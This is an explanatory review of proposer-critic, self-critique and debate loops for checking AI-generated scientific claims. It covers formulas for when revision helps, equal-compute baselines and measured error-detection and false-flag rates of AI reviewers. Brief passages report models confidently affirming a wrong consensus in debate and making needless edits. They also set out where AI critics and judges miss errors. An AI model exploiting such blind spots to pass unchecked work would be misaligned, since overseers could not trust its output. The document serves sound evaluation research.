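# Self-critique and debate loops for checking AI-generated scientific claims

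## What is a proposer-critic loop, and how is its effect measured?

In a proposer-critic loop, one language model, the proposer, makes a claim. A critic, which may be a second model or the same one prompted again, looks for errors and reports them. The proposer replies or revises, and the exchange continues until a rule stops it and a judge gives a verdict. Developers use these loops on arithmetic problems, mathematical proofs, hypotheses and whole machine-written research papers, partly because models write faster than people can check.

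In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer in the first place. One possible reply is that spotting an error is easier than avoiding it. We can test this by checking whether claims are correct more often after the loop than before it. The test requires ground truth, meaning a determination of correctness that does not depend on the loop.

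### One claim, from proposal to verdict

In an invented example, a proposer reads the data from a drug trial and claims that the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 9 mmHg compared with placebo. The critic objects that 9 mmHg is the fall within the treated group, and that pressure in the placebo group fell by 5 mmHg. The proposer revises the figure to 4 mmHg. One criticism followed by one reply or revision makes up a round. Under this loop's stopping rule, the exchange ends when the critic reports no error, which happens in the second round. Other loops run for a preset number of rounds or until the participants agree.

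The verdict rule then determines from the exchange whether the claim is accepted, rejected or left undecided. The judge that applies the rule can be a model, a person or a mechanical procedure such as a vote count. None of these steps establishes that 4 mmHg is right, which would require someone outside the loop to reanalyse the trial.

If the critic had missed the error, the loop would have passed 9 mmHg as correct, which is a false acceptance. The proposer could also have written 4 mmHg at the start and then changed this correct value in response to a mistaken objection. Measuring a loop's effect mostly means counting how many claims end in each of these outcomes.

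### What each participant sees

Loops that look alike on a diagram can differ in what the critic has in front of it.

| Arrangement | Who criticises | What the critic sees |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | The model that made the claim | The same conversation, with all its own earlier reasoning |
| Fresh critic | The same model or another | The claim, but neither the conversation behind it nor any earlier review |
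| Cross-model critic | A different model from the proposer | The claim alone, or the claim with its history |
| Debate | Two or more models, each with its own answer | Its own last answer and the other models' answers |

"Fresh" describes a critic's context and "cross-model" describes its model, so a critic can be both. An experiment that changes both at once cannot show which change mattered. Context alone can matter, since *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct errors from an outside source more readily than errors in their own output.

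The two designs that most later work builds on date from the spring of 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used three prompts to have a single model write an output, give feedback on it, and refine it. The cycle ran for at most four iterations, or until the feedback signalled a stop. In the published equations, the feedback prompt contains only the task and the latest output, while the refining prompt also contains all earlier drafts and feedback. Despite the paper's name, its critic is therefore a fresh critic running on the proposer's own model. Huang and colleagues tested self-critique proper by asking the model, in the same conversation, to review its previous answer for problems and then answer again.

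Debate between language models started with Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Three copies of ChatGPT answered a question separately. Each copy then received the other two answers along with a request for an updated response, and this happened twice. Nobody held the job of critic and nobody judged; the copies usually converged on one answer by themselves. (The paper cites a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei as its closest relative, but there a human judges the debate.)

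The design has since spread widely. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, counting only exchanges in which models can oppose each other over several rounds, and excluding self-reflection and one-way feedback. Of the 151 designs in those studies, 81.5% ran debates among copies of one model, 38.4% had a judge, and 6.0% let the participants retrieve outside documents. The typical debate therefore relies on a single model's existing knowledge. A judge, if there is one, may see little of the debate. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), the judge receives only the final answers, and only when the vote is tied.

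### When the critic guides revision

A critic can be used to tell the proposer what to change or to decide which claims pass. It can be harmful in the first use and helpful in the second, so its effect is worth calculating for each.

Suppose the proposer revises only the claims that the critic flags. Let *p* be the share of claims that are right before revision. The critic's detection rate *d* is the share of wrong claims that it flags, and its false alarm rate *f* is the share of right claims that it flags. Let *r* be the chance that revising a flagged wrong claim makes it right, and *b* the chance that revising a flagged right claim makes it wrong.

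A right claim is lost only if the critic flags it and the revision then spoils it, which happens with probability *fb*. It therefore survives with probability 1 − *fb*. A wrong claim becomes right only if the critic flags it and the revision works, which has probability *dr*. Weighting the two by how common right and wrong claims are gives the accuracy after one round:

*p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr*

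In an invented example, 70 of 100 claims are right at first, and *d* = 0.4, *r* = 0.5, *f* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3. The critic flags 12 of the 30 wrong claims, and revision corrects 6 of them. The critic also flags 14 of the 70 right claims, and revision makes an average of 4.2 of them wrong. Accuracy rises from 70% to 71.8%.

If the same critic reviews a better proposer, one that gets 90 of 100 claims right, the round repairs 2 of the 10 wrong claims but spoils 5.4 of the 90 right ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86.6%. Gains and losses balance where (1 − *p*)*dr* equals *p·fb*, which gives *p* = *dr*/(*dr* + *fb*) = 0.20/0.26, or about 77%. This critic raises accuracy when the proposer starts below that level and lowers it when the proposer starts above.

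Several papers have arrived at versions of this formula. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) wrote accuracy after self-correction as a weighted sum of keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use the same four rates as above. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses two, a correction rate (*dr*) and a corruption rate (*fb*), and calculates how the ratio between them needed for a net gain rises with initial accuracy. The correction rate has to be more than 3 times the corruption rate at 75% initial accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a round that makes more than about 5% of right answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

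Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions. The other model was more a helper than a critic, since it wasn't asked for a critique. With help from Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right ones wrong, so its accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 67.4%. Accuracy fell even though the correction rate (40%) was well above the corruption rate (27%), because Llama had started with five times as many right answers as wrong ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

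The rates also depend on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), self-correction turned right answers into wrong ones at rates of up to 2.1% on a benchmark whose solutions are easy to verify and up to 13.25% on two harder ones. Pooled across models, self-correction still beat a single first answer on every benchmark in the paper, so the bad results of 2023 do not always hold. The sizes of *d* and *f* for real scientific papers have to be measured separately.

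Comparing accuracy before and after a round of critique shows only the net change in right answers. Huang and colleagues reported that one round of self-critique took GPT-4 from 191 to 183 right answers on 200 grade-school maths problems. Reitich points out that these totals fit anything from no corrections and 8 corruptions (right answers made wrong) to 9 corrections and 17 corruptions. To distinguish these cases, evaluators need a record of each answer before and after the round.

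The formula also explains why some early results looked so good. Huang and colleagues found that earlier experiments had decided when to stop revising by using the answer key, which a scientist with a new claim doesn't have. The loop therefore never changed a right answer, so the loss term *p·fb* was zero and accuracy could not fall. On multiple-choice questions of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but fell to 38.1% after one round of self-critique without it.

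*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models a loop that runs for many rounds. It assumes that each round depends only on the latest answer, so the rates for a given question stay fixed. Accuracy on that question then converges to a limit that does not depend on where it started. For the invented critic, that limit is the break-even point of 77%, so a proposer's accuracy would rise towards 77% from 70% or fall towards it from 90%. Over a mixed set of questions, the rates probably drift because the easiest errors are fixed first, so the limit is only a rough guide.

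### When the critic decides which claims pass

The same critic could instead reject every claim it flags, without revising any. Of 100 claims, 70 of them right, it rejects 14 right ones and 12 wrong ones. It passes the other 74, of which 56, or about 76%, are right. That is a larger improvement on the original 70% than revision gave, but the critic discards 14 right claims and still accepts 18 wrong ones.

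The contrast is sharper at 90% initial accuracy, where revision lowered accuracy. Filtering passes 72 right claims and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of what passes is right. Filtering raises the share of right claims whenever *d* is larger than *f*, however good the proposer is. If *d* equals *f*, the critic rejects right and wrong claims at the same rate, and the share stays the same. Passing the critic multiplies the odds that a claim is right by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), which here is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3.

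Reitich keeps the two uses on separate axes because revision changes whether a claim is right, while a verdict only labels it. The accuracy of accepted claims means little without the share of claims accepted, since a judge that rejects nearly everything can be highly accurate on the few claims it accepts. If the loop sends rejected claims back for revision until they pass, wrong claims get repeated chances to be accepted, so the measurement also depends on the stopping rule.

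### Why a loop needs an equal-compute baseline

Even a loop that raises accuracy may be a poor use of the computing it uses. Nine calls to a model ought to do better than one, so a fair test compares the loop with an equal-compute baseline, a simpler method that uses the same amount of computing. The usual baseline is to sample several independent answers and take the majority.

The original debate results show how much hangs on this. On 100 grade-school maths problems, Du and colleagues measured 77% for a single answer, 81% for a majority vote and 85% for debate. But the vote used three answers, while three debaters with a first answer and two rounds produce nine. With margins of 3.5 to 4 points on each figure, the gap between 81% and 85% was not much to begin with. Huang and colleagues reran the experiment with the same prompt and model on the full test set of 1,319 problems:

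| Method | Answers generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Majority vote | 3 | 82.5% |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0% |
| Majority vote | 9 | 88.2% |

Debate still scores slightly higher than the three-answer vote, but five points lower than the nine-answer vote. The rerun did not include the arithmetic task on which debate had looked strongest (81.8%, against 69.0% for the vote).

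GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but studies from 2026 mostly agree with the rerun. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debating for three rounds beat a single model but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent samples. The debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each model rereads the others' transcripts every round. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate and voting at 980 matched budgets. Voting matched or beat debate at 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead at 0.5%. The gap was widest when budgets were tight. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), however, debate was slightly ahead of voting on average when both had the same compute limit.

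Besides voting, one low-compute alternative to debate is to tell a single model to work carefully and verify its answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this with ten times the usual output allowance. On a set of hard exam questions, Qwen scored 66.7% this way using 619 tokens, while a debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. The careful prompt was worded differently from the standard one, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

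A fair baseline also needs instructions as good as the loop's. One Self-Refine task is to write text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, and that this requirement appeared only in the feedback step. When they added it to the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 61.1% for their rerun of the original loop. Adding the loop to the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

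All of this evidence comes from tasks with short answers or simple checks. Two hypotheses or proofs do not match word for word, so a program cannot pick the majority answer by counting matches. Du and colleagues therefore dropped the majority baseline from their biography-writing task. For a scientific claim, the nearest equivalent to a majority vote is probably to generate several independent proposals and select one, using the same total compute as the loop. In a similar comparison by Madaan and colleagues, human raters preferred the refined output to all four of ChatGPT's independent first drafts. That favours refinement, but the raters judged which output they preferred, not whether it was correct.

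### Agreement, reviewer scores and edits

Agreement among the models may be a poor measure of a loop's effect, though it is the most natural substitute when ground truth for scientific claims is hard to obtain. In the first debate paper, Du and colleagues found that prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and more accurate final answers than prompts that made them agree sooner. Some debates also settled on a wrong answer, which the models then confidently affirmed.

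Reviewers' scores measure their preferences. Self-Refine raised GPT-4's dialogue responses from 25.4% to 74.6% on a preference score that GPT-4 itself supplied. On maths problems, where Madaan and colleagues could check the answers, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The tasks differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but nobody could infer the maths result from the dialogue result. The maths score barely changed because the critic flagged almost nothing to fix. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

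Model reviewers may also share the critic's blind spots. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research by themselves, cites ChemCrow, a chemistry agent. Its developers reported that when GPT-4 graded its own results, it often could not tell the sound ones from the faulty ones. Outsiders often cannot check the results either. Of the 24 runnable systems in the survey, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

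Counting edits is an even worse way to measure the effect, because a revision changes accuracy only when it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* describes a model that changed its clue in about 99% of turns of a word game, apparently regardless of whether its first idea was any good.

Measured accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to correctness. Automatic scoring has to extract an answer from free text, and it marks unreadable answers as wrong. If the first attempt runs out of space and the revision ends with a clean final line, the score goes up, although the model's answer may be the same. Chen and colleagues separate the change in accuracy due to answers that were readable both times from the change due to answers that became readable or stopped being so. In five tests on two very large models, answers that were readable both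 times contributed nothing to the change, while total gains ran as high as 27.5 points. The researchers say these tests had low statistical power, but the check takes little effort, and a loop's reported gain is hard to interpret without it.

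## How many errors does a critic find in a scientific paper?

A critic's value depends on its detection rate and its false alarm rate, but researchers have measured detection rates far more often. Measuring detection requires papers with known errors, so researchers either collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake or insert mistakes into published papers. Detection rates range from almost zero to about 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests rather than between the critics.

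### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a set of 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. The papers came from withdrawals on the preprint server arXiv and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published work. The set includes only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Ten models received each paper with its figures and listed every error they could find. An answer counted only if it gave the right location and a judge model confirmed that the description matched the known error. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and no other model found more than 6%.

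Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on 245 withdrawn arXiv papers, about half in mathematics. Each paper came with its authors' comment on what was wrong. A model could report up to five problems, and two judge models had to agree that one of these was the problem in the comment. o3 scored 48.2% when it read the PDF and 50.6% when it read the LaTeX source. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.0% from PDFs, largely because it reported no problem in 64.9% of the papers.

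These scores depended heavily on the choice of judge. o3's hit rate from PDFs would have been 50.2% with o3 as the only judge and 80.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge. In one case, a critic had complained about an unnumbered equation, while the authors' comment mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini accepted the match on the grounds that the two equations were very probably the same.

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI review on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, while Google's tool, PAT, found 89.7%. PAT divides a paper into segments, uses more computing on the harder ones, and merges the reports.

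The researchers print these figures next to the original 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it probably is. The older figure is o3's score on all 91 errors, including duplicated images, and came from a stricter grader. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 had already found 62.6% when allowed four attempts. The comparison between PAT and the single call is also uneven, because PAT uses far more computing and its last step searches Google to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist. Zhang and Abernethy had denied their models web access because a model might find the retraction comment online. PAT's search comes after its reviewing agents have reported, so it may not have mattered much.

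### Errors inserted for the test

Admitted errors are scarce and limited to those somebody has noticed. Researchers can get larger samples by inserting errors themselves, and they then know exactly where each error is.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the main claims of papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. Each model then tried to find the errors it had inserted, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. After this and several other filters, 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's remained. Taking one error per paper gave 713 paper-error pairs.

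Five models then read the PDFs and each returned up to ten suspect passages, in order of importance. A model scored a hit if one of its passages overlapped sufficiently with the erroneous text or if a judge model accepted the passage as a match. GPT-5 had the highest hit rate, at 39.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 19.8%. The automatic scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where two annotators agreed. A hit shows only that the model pointed to the right passage, not that it could explain what was wrong with it.

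Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, also used GPT-5 but got a higher figure. They inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The mistakes ranged from wrong citations and arithmetic slips to errors that only a specialist would recognise. Their checker uses GPT-5 twice, first to look for mistakes and then to remove false positives. Averaged over three runs, it found 60.0% of the inserted mistakes:

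| Where the mistake was | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 66.7% |
| Tables and figures | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
| Cross-references | 53.8% |

With 90 mistakes spread over four categories, the differences between rows may be chance.

In three 2026 studies, GPT-5.5 found about 60% to 81% of the errors inserted into papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) altered papers from eight subject areas, ranging from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a system that goes through the paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) put 357 errors into 30 recent preprints. With long reviewing instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61.3% of those in astrophysics papers and 81.1% of those in machine-learning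 papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71.

Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. He made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. All seven of the errors that no system caught were deletions. From one paper, for example, he deleted the statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers reported only the results that worked.

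The table gives the best result from each study.

| Study | Known errors | What counted as a hit | Best detection rate | Were false flags measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91, admitted by authors | Location and description match | 21.1% (o3) | Every flag not on the list counted as false |
| Zhang and Abernethy | One problem in each of 245 withdrawn papers | One of five problems matches, according to two judge models | 50.6% (o3) | Estimated by judge models |
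| Jayaram and colleagues | 29, from SPOT | Logically equivalent description | 89.7% (PAT) | Not on these papers |
| Xi and colleagues | 713, inserted by models | One of ten passages matches | 39.1% (GPT-5) | No |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90, inserted by the researchers | Researchers' own check | 60.0% (GPT-5) | Yes, by people, on other papers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Inserted, in eight subject areas | Flag on the altered passage | 71.6% (GPT-5.5) | Only through users' complaints |
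| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357, inserted by models | Majority of three judge models | 81.1% (GPT-5.5) | Yes, by models and software, on unaltered copies |
| Litvak | 100, inserted or deleted | One judge model | 71% (GPT-5.5) | No |

### Why the detection rates differ

GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors in *FLAWS* and 60% in *To Err Is Human*. The filtering in *FLAWS* probably explains much of the gap. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 search for its own errors and removed the 53% it found, which reduced the set from 1,358 errors to 632. The 39.1% therefore applies to a set deliberately made difficult and is not an estimate of the share of all errors that GPT-5 would find.

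The number of guesses matters even more. GPT-5 scored 39.1% in *FLAWS*, but would have scored 9.0% if only its top-ranked passage had counted. It usually returned nine passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro four, so part of GPT-5's lead came from returning more passages. Litvak saw the same tendency. The GPT-5.5 run that caught 71 errors produced 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper, and someone would have to read them all.

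The severity of the errors also affects the scores, though less obviously. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, critics found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. But trivial errors are not necessarily easier to find, since Bianchi and colleagues' checker did no better on wrong cross-references than on wrong formulas. A critic's score on a test of small errors, high or low, may therefore not show whether it would notice that a paper's main claim is false. *FLAWS* is the most informative here because every inserted error was meant to invalidate a claim.

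Figures explain some of the low scores on SPOT. Twenty-seven of its 91 errors are duplicated or manipulated images, and o3 found none of these in four attempts. GPT-4.1, a much weaker critic overall, found 44.4% of them. On the 48 errors detectable from text alone, o3's single-run detection rate fell from 34.6% to 25.7% when Son and colleagues removed the figures, although scores varied by about seven points from run to run. Most of the other models scored higher without the figures, which seem to have distracted them.

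The instructions given to the critic can matter as much as the choice of model. When Jayaram and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for an error report, it found more than half of the proof errors from SPOT. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked it in one sentence to write a referee report, it found 2.4% of the mathematical errors inserted into astrophysics papers. With long instructions listing what to check, it found 45.2%. The two studies used different errors, but the 2.4% and 45.2% figures are for the same set. A model asked only for a review may not check the equations.

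Nobody knows how well either inserted or admitted errors represent the errors in ordinary papers. Many inserted errors create a contradiction, such as a number in the abstract that no longer agrees with the results, and a critic can catch these by comparing passages. An honest conceptual mistake is more likely to run consistently through the paper. Xi and colleagues allowed for this by letting the model that inserted the errors change several passages to support one error. Admitted errors occurred naturally, but they include only the errors that somebody found. Litvak adds that the kinds of error critics miss could also be the most common.

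### How many flags are false

The usual measure of false flags is precision, the share of a critic's flags that point to real errors. Published precision figures vary even more than the detection rates. On SPOT, o3's precision was 6.1%. In *To Err Is Human*, people examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

Part of this difference comes from the newer model and the second pass that removes doubtful flags, but the definition of a real error probably matters more. Son and colleagues counted any flag outside their list as false. They defend this with expert case studies, which found only one real error missing from the list, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Bianchi and colleagues counted any objective mistake as real, however small. Human reviewers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning that they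 might affect how someone reads or uses the results. These made up only about 27% of all flags.

Some of those errors were serious. In one paper on optimal control, the checker flagged a calculation that treated a policy with a single fixed action as if it had a probability density. According to the human reviewer, this error invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. The false flags often had mundane causes. In one case, the text-recognition software had dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as an error.

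The 83.2% may also overstate how well the checker performs in general. The 60 papers came from those in which the checker had already flagged a possibly substantive mistake, which were 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. The reviewers had also built the checker.

Zhang and Abernethy had no complete list of the errors in the papers they tested, so they asked two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, whether each flagged error was real. Counting only the flags that both judges accepted, o3's precision was 29.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 55.0% of o3's flags, while o3 accepted 36.9% of its own. Because the judges differed this much, the precision estimate is not very reliable.

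Zubeldia and colleagues ran the same critics on the altered papers and on unaltered copies to measure both detection and false flags. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on the unaltered copies were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Pooled over the stronger systems, 30% of them were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers. These figures come from model judges and software, with no human check. The component that checked the mathematics flags is also part of Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewing system and one of the systems tested.

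A critic can achieve high precision by raising few points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) scored models on papers from Nature-family journals against a list of points that people wrote. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but raised only 26.6% of the points. Two Claude Opus models had a lower precision, 71 to 76%, and raised 38 to 39% of the points.

Users notice the false flags. In Google's pilot at two computer science conferences, over 90% of authors who answered a survey found PAT's feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other found it mostly or entirely factual. Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public and report that most complaints about its comments concerned false positives and nitpicks.

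### Precision depends on how common errors are

Even a perfectly measured precision would not carry over from one set of papers to another. Suppose that a critic flags 60% of papers with a claim-breaking error and 10% of papers without one. In the earlier notation, *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1, and *p* is the share of papers that are right. Out of all papers, a share (1 − *p*)*d* are wrong and flagged, and a share *pf* are right and flagged. Precision is therefore

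*(1 − p)d / [(1 − p)d + pf]*

The table applies this invented critic to three sets of 1,000 papers:

| Papers with an error | Wrong papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Precision | Wrong papers among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 86% | 200 of 650 (31%) |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 40 of 850 (5%) |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% | 8 of 890 (1%) |

Every row uses the same critic, so a flag always multiplies the odds that a paper is wrong by *d*/*f*, which is 6 here. The odds before the flag differ from row to row. As errors become rarer, fewer wrong papers get through, but false flags go from a minority of all flags to a majority.

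Every paper in SPOT, *FLAWS* and Zhang and Abernethy's set of withdrawn papers contains an error, a case the table does not include. These tests cannot measure *f*, the share of sound papers that receive a flag, because they include no sound papers. The unaltered copies used by Zubeldia and colleagues come closer, but many of them turned out to contain genuine mistakes, and the reported rate is the share of flags that were false. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 of the unaltered papers, and the adjudicators judged only 2.8% of these flags clearly false.

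This makes such a critic hard to use as a filter. The checker of Bianchi and colleagues flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers. A rule that rejected every flagged paper would reject nearly all of them, sound or not, and filtering helps only if *d* is larger than *f*. The rule would have to use the number or severity of the flags instead. Some evidence suggests that the number is informative. Nguyen and colleagues compared well-received and poorly received papers, judging reception by citations, awards, review scores and acceptance, though reception is only a rough stand-in for correctness. In OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 made about 16 comments on the average well-received paper and 22 on the average poorly received one, and in 83% of pairs the poorly received paper drew more comments.

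### From human papers to AI-generated claims

People wrote nearly all the papers in these tests. AI-generated papers seem likely to contain errors more often, though none of these studies measures this. If they do, they belong nearer the top row of the table, and a flag would be more likely to be correct, and a pass less likely, than on a human-written paper.

AI-generated papers may also contain more errors each. If a paper has three errors and a critic finds each one independently with a probability of 0.6, the critic has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of finding at least one, but only about a 22% chance (0.6³) of finding all three. It would usually find a reason to reject the paper, but would be poor at guiding a complete repair. The 94% is probably too high, because a critic that misses one error of a certain kind will probably miss the next one too.

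The kinds of error may differ as well. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested citation entries written by three recent models and found that only 46 to 54% were fully correct. Missing information was the most common fault. GPT-5 had the highest rate of invented fields, at 2.2%. Software can easily find a missing volume number, but missing information about methods is harder to detect, as Litvak's seven undetected deletions show.

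*FLAWS* comes closest to testing critics on machine-made errors, since models wrote all of them. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini had inserted but only 30.9% of its own. The other four models also found GPT-5's errors harder, by a similar or larger proportion, so the gap may not reflect a blind spot for its own mistakes. GPT-5 had also already searched for these errors and missed them. Models made all the errors in the test on request, and a critic may find the mistakes a proposer makes when it is trying to be right more convincing.

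The largest gap in these studies is probably that their detection rates cover only errors visible in the manuscript. Son and colleagues removed errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, and Zhang and Abernethy excluded software bugs and unreliable raw data. When an AI system has also run the experiments, a bug in its analysis code can produce a paper that is consistent throughout but wrong.

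## Does a separate critic do better than self-critique?

The critics in the previous section mostly read papers written by people. When a model has made the claim, developers can ask it to critique its own work in the same session, or they can give the claim to a fresh session of the same model or to a different model. Some evidence suggests that a strong critic from a different model finds more errors, but it is hard to tell whether this is because the critic is different or because it is better. The evidence that a fresh session alone helps is mixed.

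### Self-critique in 2023

Huang and colleagues had models critique their own answers without outside feedback on whether those answers were right. The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths problems. In the last column, revisions stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key.

| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
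| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | Not tested |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |

Each score except GPT-3.5's is based on 200 questions, so GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of 1.5 points is only three questions. But none of the four models improved on its first answers, either on this test or on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where Llama 2's score fell from 64.0% to 37.5% after one round.

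When Huang and colleagues used an answer key to stop GPT-4 from changing its correct answers, its score rose 2 points instead of falling 6.5. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the maths problems, and it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

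The wording of the review request changed the size of the loss. On the maths problems, GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points in one round when asked to report any serious problems, but only 0.5 when asked to verify its answer and explain. For Llama 2, the same change reduced the loss from 18.5 points to 4. On the everyday-knowledge questions, however, Llama 2 did much worse with the second wording than with the first, so neither wording was safe in general.

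### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-critique can fail because the model doesn't find the error or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, including sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in four of the tasks, and a mostly automatic procedure marked it in the fifth. The annotators had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly.

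The models did much worse. The best, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in 52.9% of cases. Asking the models to judge each step separately made them better at locating mistakes, but they also flagged more of the solutions that had no mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra call gives the model another chance to report a mistake, whether or not one exists.

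To test correction separately, the researchers told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was, had it write a different step there, and let it finish the solution from that point. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong final answers and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. Some right answers were at risk because a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. Redoing a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers. The models of 2023 could therefore often fix an error once told where it was.

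Even with this help, the net effect depends on initial accuracy, as in the revision formula given earlier. On the shuffled-objects task, PaLM 2 corrected 43.9% of its wrong answers but changed 6.7% of its right ones to wrong, so revision raises accuracy only if it starts below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. These figures are rough because the 6.7% represents only three of 45 right answers.

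The study also compares same-model and cross-model critics, though it wasn't designed to. PaLM 2 scored at most 24.7% at locating mistakes in its own solutions, while GPT-4 scored 52.9% on the same solutions and GPT-3.5 scored at most 14.8%. A critic from another model can therefore do worse than the model that wrote the solutions.

Both studies are now dated. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports gains from self-correction, so the claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds in general. But newer models could still be worse at correcting an error in their own text than the same error in someone else's.

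### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* tests this by placing the same wrong answer to a question in one of two positions. In one version, the answer appears in the user's message, and the model replies. In the other, it appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The question and surrounding text stay the same. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it had the knowledge to correct both.

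The benchmark measures the gap as a "blind spot":

*blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)*

On one set of maths problems, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was the user's and 65.5% of the time when it was its own. The blind spot is 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. A value of zero would mean the model was equally accurate in both cases.

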